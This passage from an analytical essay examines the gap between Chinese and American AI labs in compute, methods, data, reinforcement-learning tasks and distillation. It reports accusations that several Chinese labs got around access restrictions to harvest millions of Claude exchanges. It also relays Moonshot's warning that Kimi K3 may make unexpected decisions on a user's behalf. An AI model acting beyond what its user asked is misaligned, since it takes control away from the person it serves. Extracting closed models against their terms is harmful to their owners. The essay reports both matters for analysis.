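Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of proteins. Google's DeepMind announced it in late 2020 but revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. He thinks the academics got close quickly but probably did not match DeepMind's efficiency. DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2 on the same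 day the academics published their results.

Ideas spread even faster among labs that publish. K3 uses latent attention from DeepSeek's V2. It also uses the routing method from V3, but calculates the biases directly instead of adjusting them step by step. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm that Moonshot had improved and used for K2. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean government-backed model with 688 billion parameters that also uses latent attention and follows Moonshot's findings on the number of attention heads.

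American labs can use all this too, without having to reconstruct it from hints. Ho points out that researchers move in both directions. Imitation probably helps Chinese labs more, because the side that is behind has more to learn, but even perfect imitation would only give both sides the same methods. The prediction that a tenfold compute gap causes a lag of about 11 months already assumes equal methods, so imitating published or leaked ideas can't by itself explain why the actual lag is shorter.

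Copying could still help by reducing the number of experiments a lab needs. A lab that already knows what works can put a larger share of its compute into its flagship's final run, so the gap between flagship models is smaller than the gap in total compute. If Chinese labs commonly did this, they would spend an unusually large share of their research compute on final runs. Epoch AI finds a higher share at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considers its sample of three companies too small to settle the matter. MiniMax and Z.ai both spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research.

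Copying also takes time. Ho notes that a lab that learned a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, it nearly doubles in those three months.

### Methods that pay more at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think that better methods favour the labs with the most compute. They define the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. Most earlier research treated f as a constant, so a method that halves the compute for a small model would also halve it for a large one.

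To test this, they trained small language models using the Transformer and the LSTM, the leading design before it, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the gain is about 77-fold. At 2023 budgets, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer would alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Most of the smaller changes they tested, such as newer activation functions, position encodings and normalisation methods, brought modest savings that hardly depended on scale.

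The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which makes the gain about 2.2 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. If two labs with a tenfold gap in compute switched to such a method on the same day, the larger lab's lead would grow from 10 times to about 22 times, measured by the compute the old method would need to match their results. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones.

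They also point out that a method of this kind may look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab without the compute for a large test might never find it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a lab that relies on small experiments will sometimes pick the wrong idea. Ho adds that labs with plenty of compute developed most of the important innovations, including modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence, because some of those ideas may not have needed much compute to discover.

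In an essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI's Ho finds the paper's idea that some gains grow with scale plausible but is wary of its numbers. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 come from extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho suspects that better data explains a lot of what people call algorithmic progress.

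Patel and Han found some support for this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with the recipes and public datasets of different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, much less than better data did. But Patel and Han think the new recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which this figure doesn't capture. Large runs can fail because their numbers become unstable or the chips run out of memory, and many improvements since 2019 fix such problems. Those fixes help most at a lab that can afford a very large run.

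It is unclear how far this applies to Chinese and American labs today. Both sides have used Transformers for years, and the MIT experiments cover neither mixture of experts nor reinforcement learning. Reasoning may be another method that helps only above a certain scale, since Ho thinks it would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. But DeepSeek reached the necessary scale with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too much compute for university groups but has so far been within reach of the leading Chinese labs.

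### How much of the gap efficiency can cover

V3 is the strongest evidence for a Chinese efficiency advantage. It took about 1.5 times as much compute as Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, American models of similar size, and scored 5.8 points higher than Gemma and 3.8 higher than Maverick on the ECI. Converted to that index, the gain from scaling up Meta's Llama models is roughly nine points for every tenfold increase in compute, so V3's extra compute should account for fewer than two points of its lead. The rest corresponds to an efficiency advantage of between 1.7 and 2.8 times. This probably overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Maverick was a disappointment and Gemma was not Google's best model.

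The comparison with GPT-4o gave an estimate of 2.6 to 5.3, but it depends on a guess about OpenAI's compute. Later evidence suggests a lower figure, since Moonshot's yearly efficiency gain is about the same as the field's and V4-Flash's saving in training compute is modest.

A reasonable estimate is that Chinese labs get about twice as much out of their training compute as American labs do, and three times at most. They may have no advantage if closed American models are much more efficient than open ones. Because lag depends on the logarithm of compute, a factor of two makes up about 30% of a tenfold shortfall, and a factor of three makes up almost half. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this would cut the predicted lag from 11 months to between six and eight. Better methods could therefore explain why a measured lag is seven months rather than 11, but a lag of four months would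 require another explanation as well.

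## What data advantages exist and what they are worth

The estimate that Chinese labs get about twice as much out of their training compute combines the effects of better methods and better data. Labs train on public text, text they license or own, records of people using their products, and tasks built for reinforcement learning. American labs probably have more of everything except public text, but the effect is surprisingly hard to find in test scores.

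### Public text

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which was a lot in 2024. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, according to *GLM-5* (2026), and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. The American open-weight models of 2026 include some trained on less data than GLM-5 and V4-Pro and some trained on more. Nvidia reports 20 trillion tokens in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives 45 trillion for the first model from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines Lab. The first four rows of the table come from Epoch AI's data on open-weight models.

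| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | US | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | China | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | China | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | China | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
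| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | China | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | US | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 |
| Inkling, July 2026 | US | 41 billion | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video | 1,100 |

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters, shown in the last column, had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The ratio also rises when models use fewer active parameters, so this growth does not mean labs found three times as much text each year. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 trained on almost the same number of tokens, but K2's ratio is about 13 times higher because it has a thirteenth of the active parameters. DeepSeek's token count only roughly doubled in the 16 months between V3 and V4.

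Token counts are also a poor measure of how much text a lab has. The same text can produce more tokens with one tokenizer than with another. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that the Korean model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tried. Developers also repeat data. By Epoch AI's figures, CodeT5+, a programming model from 2023, was trained on its 51.5 billion tokens almost eleven times. Inkling's total includes images, audio and video, so it may have been trained on no more text than V4-Pro.

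More tokens have not produced the best open model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models, compares several open models on the same tests. Inkling is far ahead of the others in factual accuracy, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is far ahead on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Extra data could explain Inkling's knowledge of facts, though so could its size of 975 billion total parameters. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the two best open models on Artificial Analysis's general index in the summer of 2026, codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

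Quantity no longer separates the two sides, partly because they collect text from the same public web. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe pretraining as a stage for which everyone had the same data. Nvidia gives away much of the data it has collected and cleaned, and this makes up about 70% of Motif 3's training data. The remaining difference is skill in choosing data. For GLM-5, Z.ai trained a classifier to find pages with useful facts in material of otherwise middling quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their flagships, so they could have an advantage in quantity that outsiders cannot see.

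### Licensed and private text

Outsiders know least about the text that labs license or own. Z.ai uses books and papers as well as web pages, and DeepSeek prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when it collected long documents for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* does not explain how the company obtained these documents.

Private code is the clearest case of text worth paying for, because rivals have not trained on it and it often comes with tests. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed startups just for their code. Richer labs can presumably buy more private code. Nobody seems to have measured how much training on it improves a model, and most of its value may come from turning it into tasks for reinforcement learning.

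### Records of users at work

When a programmer rejects a coding agent's change and asks for a different one, the record shows where the model went wrong and what the person wanted. Kourabi and Patel say such records allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Both companies also improved their models in other ways, so this example doesn't show how much the records contributed.

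American labs should have far more of these records. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Nathan Lambert, who visited Chinese labs, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that even in China most AI developers build with Claude, despite a nominal ban. Open weights make the Chinese labs' shortage worse, because other companies can run the models and keep the records. Fireworks, an American host of open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day.

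Labs cannot always train on the records they have. Contracts with business customers often forbid it. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, but Kourabi and Patel think company politics has kept it from using that data to train Gemini.

Chinese models are closest to American ones on agent tasks, where they should be furthest behind if records of work were very valuable. Either the records add little to test scores on these tasks, or Chinese labs get much of the benefit another way, for instance by training on the outputs of American models.

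Records of real work may matter more for qualities that the tests don't measure. Moonshot AI concedes "a noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best American models. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this behaviour to training that emphasised long, hard tasks, but faults of this kind show up in records of real work. Moonshot has some records of its own and bases internal tests on problems that recur in them.

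### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but someone has to build most of the tasks for reinforcement learning. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, and the environment is the software in which the model works. In a typical coding task, the environment contains a program with a bug, the prompt asks the model to fix it, and the grader runs tests that failed before the fix.

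Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter and found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Labs that want exclusive use pay four or five times as much, which suggests that they value keeping good tasks from their rivals.

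Tasks also lose value as models improve, so a large stock built for last year's model is worth much less this year. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because each reward then equals the group's average. Buyers want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may drop them once it solves about 70%. For GLM-5, Z.ai looked for mathematics and science problems that its previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve.

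American labs spend heavily on training data and environments. Barber and Denain cite The Information's report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Lambert had heard that the leading labs spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Both figures are second-hand, and there is no comparable figure for a Chinese lab. Researchers in China told Lambert that the data they could buy there was fairly poor and that it was often better to build environments themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba can use their own labelling teams.

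Chinese labs may also buy from American suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe the data company Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Lambert wanted to know whether Chinese labs bought the same environments as American ones, but his account mentions no such purchases.

A lab can make coding tasks from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to programs on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It kept those that came with a usable test and ended up with 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 GitHub tasks for V3.2, and Z.ai built more than 10,000 software environments for GLM-5. Office tasks are harder to collect this way because companies do not publish their expense reports and customer databases.

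Any advantage American labs get from purchased environments should therefore be clearest in office work, but it appears small there. Kimi K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 matched Fable 5 on a spreadsheet test, 34.8 to 34.7, and trailed it 63.3 to 69.9 on questions about office documents. Spending on data also does not guarantee a better model. Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a data contractor with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, but Meta's Muse Wonder still scored slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

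Tasks may matter less than the compute needed to use them. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute to train on one task. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate, because it makes expensive tasks look like good value. But if the estimate is roughly right, 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $100 million to buy and another $240 million to use. A lab with few chips would find it harder to get the compute than to buy the tasks. For comparison, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

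### Data made from compute

Labs can also have a model write training data. Nvidia, for example, reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it had a small Qwen model from Alibaba rewrite fairly high-quality web pages in up to five ways each, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

Rewriting web text takes little compute. The Qwen model has 3 billion active parameters, and generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating 2.1 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Reading the originals took a similar order of magnitude. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule. The rewriting therefore used well under 1% of the compute needed to train one large model, so a lab with little compute can easily do it.

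Nvidia also measured the value of some synthetic data by training a model on 100 billion more tokens, with and without questions and answers that another model had written in the style of public test questions.

| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Programming, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

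GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 30.8% is barely better than guessing, and the large gain on that test may mostly reflect the model learning how to handle such questions. The gain on MMLU-Pro is more typical. Using the slope that Mertens and colleagues fitted for that test, it is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute. In another of Nvidia's experiments, synthetic legal data raised the average score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic data seems to help most with the kind of task it imitates.

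Other labs are more wary of synthetic text in pretraining. Z.ai tried to keep all of it out of the mathematics and science documents for GLM-5, and DeepSeek removes automatically generated web pages because training on them can make a model worse. Both still use synthetic or agent-generated data at later stages.

Compute matters much more for synthetic data on hard problems, because a model has to attempt each problem many times to produce enough good solutions. According to Sebastian Raschka, Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million attempts in training Inkling. It had started this stage with data from other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A lab with a strong unreleased model can use that model's data instead. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. Epoch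 AI lists synthetic data among the uses of the rest but cannot determine its share.

### China's supposed data advantage

When most commercial AI recognised faces or recommended products, many people expected China's large population and extensive state records to give its companies an advantage. Some also argue that Chinese labs have an advantage in language models because they can use copyrighted books and papers more freely.

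Little of this has shown up in language models. DeepSeek says its training data for V4 includes web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, and Z.ai describes similar data for GLM-5. Neither mentions government records, though a company might choose not to disclose them. Lambert often heard about government help but could not tell how much there was, and saw no sign that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions.

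China's large population produces a lot of Chinese text, but American labs can collect whatever is public, and Nvidia's training data includes Chinese. GLM-130B, a Chinese model from 2022, was trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English. ByteDance also has private conversations from over 100 million daily Doubao users, which American labs cannot collect, but there is no good evidence that its models are better than DeepSeek's. Most people probably do not ask Doubao for the kind of work that agents find difficult.

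The copyright argument is the hardest to check because labs on both sides say so little about where they got their books. If freer access to books gave Chinese labs a large advantage, their models should be unusually knowledgeable, but the open model with by far the best factual accuracy in *K2-Horizon* was the American one, Inkling. Differences in model size could easily hide a small advantage.

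### Why data is harder to test than compute

Outsiders can estimate a lab's compute from chip sales, electrical power and model size, but they have no similar way to estimate its data. Even labs that publish their weights disclose little about their training data. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of Inkling's training data, and Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 gives no token count.

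Data quality also has no common unit. A lab can measure what a dataset adds by training a model with and without it, as Nvidia did, but the result applies to one model and a few benchmarks. Few labs publish such experiments for pretraining data, and none seem to be public for user records or purchased environments at the frontier.

Data and compute also overlap, so the same advantage can be counted twice. If a lab uses a billion dollars' worth of chip time to write training examples, an estimate of its compute access already includes that advantage, and it should not be added again as a data advantage. A study that counts only the final training run, as Mertens and colleagues' does, leaves out this chip time and wrongly attributes the gain to the developer's skill.

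Better data also shouldn't be counted as a separate explanation for the short Chinese lag, because DeepSeek V3's estimated efficiency advantage of 1.7 to 2.8 times over similar American models already includes any gain from better data. The American labs' larger stock of user records and environments should lengthen the lag if it has any effect, which makes a lag of only four months harder to explain.

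## How much distillation from US models contributes

Better methods and data might explain a lag of six to eight months, but some measured lags are only about four months. Distillation could explain the difference.

### What a student can learn from a teacher

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability p(x) to every token x that might come next, and the student gives it q(x). Training adjusts the student to minimise

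−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose a text begins "The largest city in Australia is", and the teacher gives Sydney 80% and Melbourne 15%. From this one position, the student learns that Sydney is the likely answer and that Melbourne is a much better guess than Paris.

Someone who only pays for access to a closed model can't train a student on the teacher's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models in the United States, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the labs' programming interfaces don't reveal them. A customer sees that the teacher wrote "Sydney" and can train a student to write the same. Over many samples, each token appears about as often as its probability suggests, so the student can learn the same thing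 from text but needs more of it. Most people now call training on a teacher's text "distillation", though Lambert prefers "synthetic data".

A customer can also use the teacher as a judge. The student writes its own answers, the teacher grades them, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is useful for tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check whether the answer is right.

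The most valuable text for distillation is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows the steps to a solution as well as the solution itself. OpenAI hides this reasoning by default. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning and then hid it, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. Someone with ordinary paid access to a closed model can train on its answers and use it as a judge, but usually can't get its full reasoning. With an open-weight model, anyone can get the reasoning and the token probabilities too.

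### The R1 experiment

DeepSeek openly tested distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI collected the results on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (a set of mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (a science test).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
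| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came within about seven points of R1 on AIME and nine on GPQA. The smallest scored only about a third as high as R1 on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

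DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, training the 32B model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations to turn its base model V3 into R1. Passing on the skill therefore took less than a hundredth of the compute needed to develop it, even if DeepSeek went through the examples several times.

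Distillation saved much less compute over all of training. If Alibaba trained the 32B model on the same 18 trillion tokens as the larger version, pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a total of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Distillation replaced most of the reinforcement learning, which was only about 15% of R1's compute, and didn't reduce the compute needed for pretraining. If reinforcement learning had taken half of the compute, copying its results perfectly would have halved the total. The possible saving has therefore probably grown as labs have put more compute into reinforcement learning.

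Anson Ho of Epoch AI measures the saving differently, by how much less pretraining compute a distilled model needs to reach a given score. He finds that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The reduction is smaller on GPQA probably in part because GPQA requires more factual knowledge, which small models lack and training on 4 billion tokens adds little of. The 7B student scores 13 points lower than the 32B student on GPQA, but only 1.5 points lower on MATH.

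Converting scores to compute also exaggerates the difference. If ordinary models improve slowly on a test as they grow, even a modest gain from distillation corresponds to an enormous amount of extra pretraining. Comparing distilled models with models not trained to reason would also attribute to distillation the benefit of reasoning itself, which a lab could get from its own reinforcement learning.

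Ho therefore looks for cases where a model keeps a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped to build, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can explain only part of the saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests of factual recall, as the models distilled from R1 did.

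### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Moonshot and MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working as an agent, while DeepSeek wanted reasoning data and used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model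 within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger and cover more labs.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
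|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

These counts are only a rough guide to how much training data each lab got, because Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its engineering. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the responses. That would give them records of real work that Chinese labs otherwise lack, paired with answers from a stronger model.

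The US government made its first broad accusation in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memo that actors, most of them Chinese, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also said the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

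In July, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of training it on outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers responded that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

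Xia's dates may be too favourable to Moonshot. The SemiAnalysis timeline implies that Fable 5 first came out in early June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be enough to add some of Fable's outputs to the last stage of post-training. Fable could then have improved K3 without being the source of most of K3's ability.

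On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun) of distilling frontier AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation a "critical core" of how these companies develop models and repeated the claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes is a weaker charge than government direction. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

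Some of the details are hard to reconcile. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to training V3 and R1, and listed the American models involved. But V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, before almost every model on the list, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only some versions of GPT-4 are old enough, although DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later updates. Anthropic's account also gives limited support to the claim about K3, because it says Moonshot drew mostly on Opus models. It does describe an attempt to distill Fable 5, but by Z.ai, which gave up.

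China's foreign ministry told the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

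The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, since Thinking Machines and Nvidia both trained on text generated by Chinese models. But Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of those models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

Outsiders can hardly check the volumes, because only Anthropic holds the records, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse provides some independent evidence. Epoch AI notes that these comparisons suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Ho is unsure how far to trust the method. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's. Most of the accused labs probably trained on American models' outputs to some extent, but that doesn't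 establish how much their models improved as a result.

### Estimates of the saving

Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. He considers it the most convincing way a lab with little compute might keep up, because it helps followers more than leaders, but he calls the evidence patchy.

Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects, he estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His team used 20 billion tokens of example answers for Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. So the two labs had enough data to improve their post-training meaningfully. He still doubts that the data was a crucial factor or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

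Lambert also called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be too dismissive, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to teach reasoning to the Qwen models, though a large model that already reasons well would presumably gain less from such examples. In any case, the July figure is 80 times higher.

His main argument is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and that training on a teacher's text can't replace it. A student that only imitates good solutions sees few of the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it takes a wrong turn on the fifth step of a long task, the teacher's examples may not show how to recover, because the teacher never took that turn. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and the student's developer has to do it on its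 own chips.

A teacher can still make this stage more productive by writing the tasks and grading the attempts. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude for both, and Xiaomi used it to judge answers and prepare data for reinforcement learning. Even with this help, a lab has to generate the attempts.

Lambert also describes distillation as a way to buy compute. A Chinese lab may have more money than it can spend on chips, and a subscription to an American model lets it use chips it could never import. But generating the text takes fairly little compute. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only about 8 × 10²³ operations to write 400 billion tokens, or 8% of the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Most of the text's value comes from the research and training that made the teacher model good.

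The measured lag limits how large the saving can be. The table applies the lag formula to a tenfold compute gap and assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year. The last column assumes that Chinese labs also get twice as much out of their compute through better methods and data.

| Saving from distillation | Predicted lag with equal methods | Predicted lag with a twofold advantage in methods |
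|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 8 months |
| Twofold | 8 months | 4 months |
| Threefold | 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Fivefold | 3 months | None |

If Chinese labs' methods do have a twofold advantage, a fivefold compute saving from distillation would leave no lag. The best estimates of the lag are four to seven months, so under the same assumption distillation should cut compute needs by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.2 and shorten the lag by one to four months. If Chinese methods are no better than American ones, distillation could cut compute needs more than fourfold, which is closer to Ho's guess.

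It is uncertain how much distillation contributes relative to methods, because the estimate of a twofold advantage from methods comes largely from DeepSeek V3, which may have learned from GPT-4's outputs. If it did, some of that advantage came from distillation. And if efficiency at the frontier grows tenfold a year, the compute gap alone would produce a lag of seven months, leaving little for distillation or methods to explain.

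### Direct tests and comparisons

Anthropic ran one direct test in 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real programs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore made the copied data clearly less useful, but the student trained on summaries still did fairly well, which suggests that hiding it removes only part of the benefit. The test can't determine how much distillation adds overall, because both students learned from Claude and there is no score for a similar model that didn't.

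Comparisons between Chinese labs suggest that beyond a certain amount, more copied data adds little. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai had the two best open models on the general index from Artificial Analysis, although by Anthropic's figures they had fewer exchanges with Claude per day than Alibaba or DeepSeek. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day if its campaign ran from the start of May to the end of July, and DeepSeek averaged nearly 900,000 in its two weeks. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 and Z.ai about 200,000. This evidence is weak because the figures cover different periods and only Claude.

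ByteDance is the closest thing to a control, since it reportedly refuses to distil and the US agencies left it off their list. Its models have fallen behind those of rivals with less compute. If its refusal to distil is the reason, distillation contributes a lot. But ByteDance has other handicaps, and a team that has fallen behind has a motive to blame a rule set by its leadership.

Kimi K3's strengths fit the accusations better. According to Anthropic, the Chinese labs mostly targeted programming, tool use and agent work, where K3 came closest to the American models. K3 was much further behind in cyberattacks, which American labs try to stop their models from helping with. But programming and agents are also what Chinese labs most want to sell, so they would have focused their own reinforcement learning on them anyway.

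Anthropic says that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it collected solutions to security problems from another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.3 still trailed the frontier by six to seven months on security tests in October. That lag is no shorter than UK AISI's estimate for open models in mid-2026, though the two estimates rest on different tests, and GLM-5.3 might have been further behind without the copied data.

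### Closing off access

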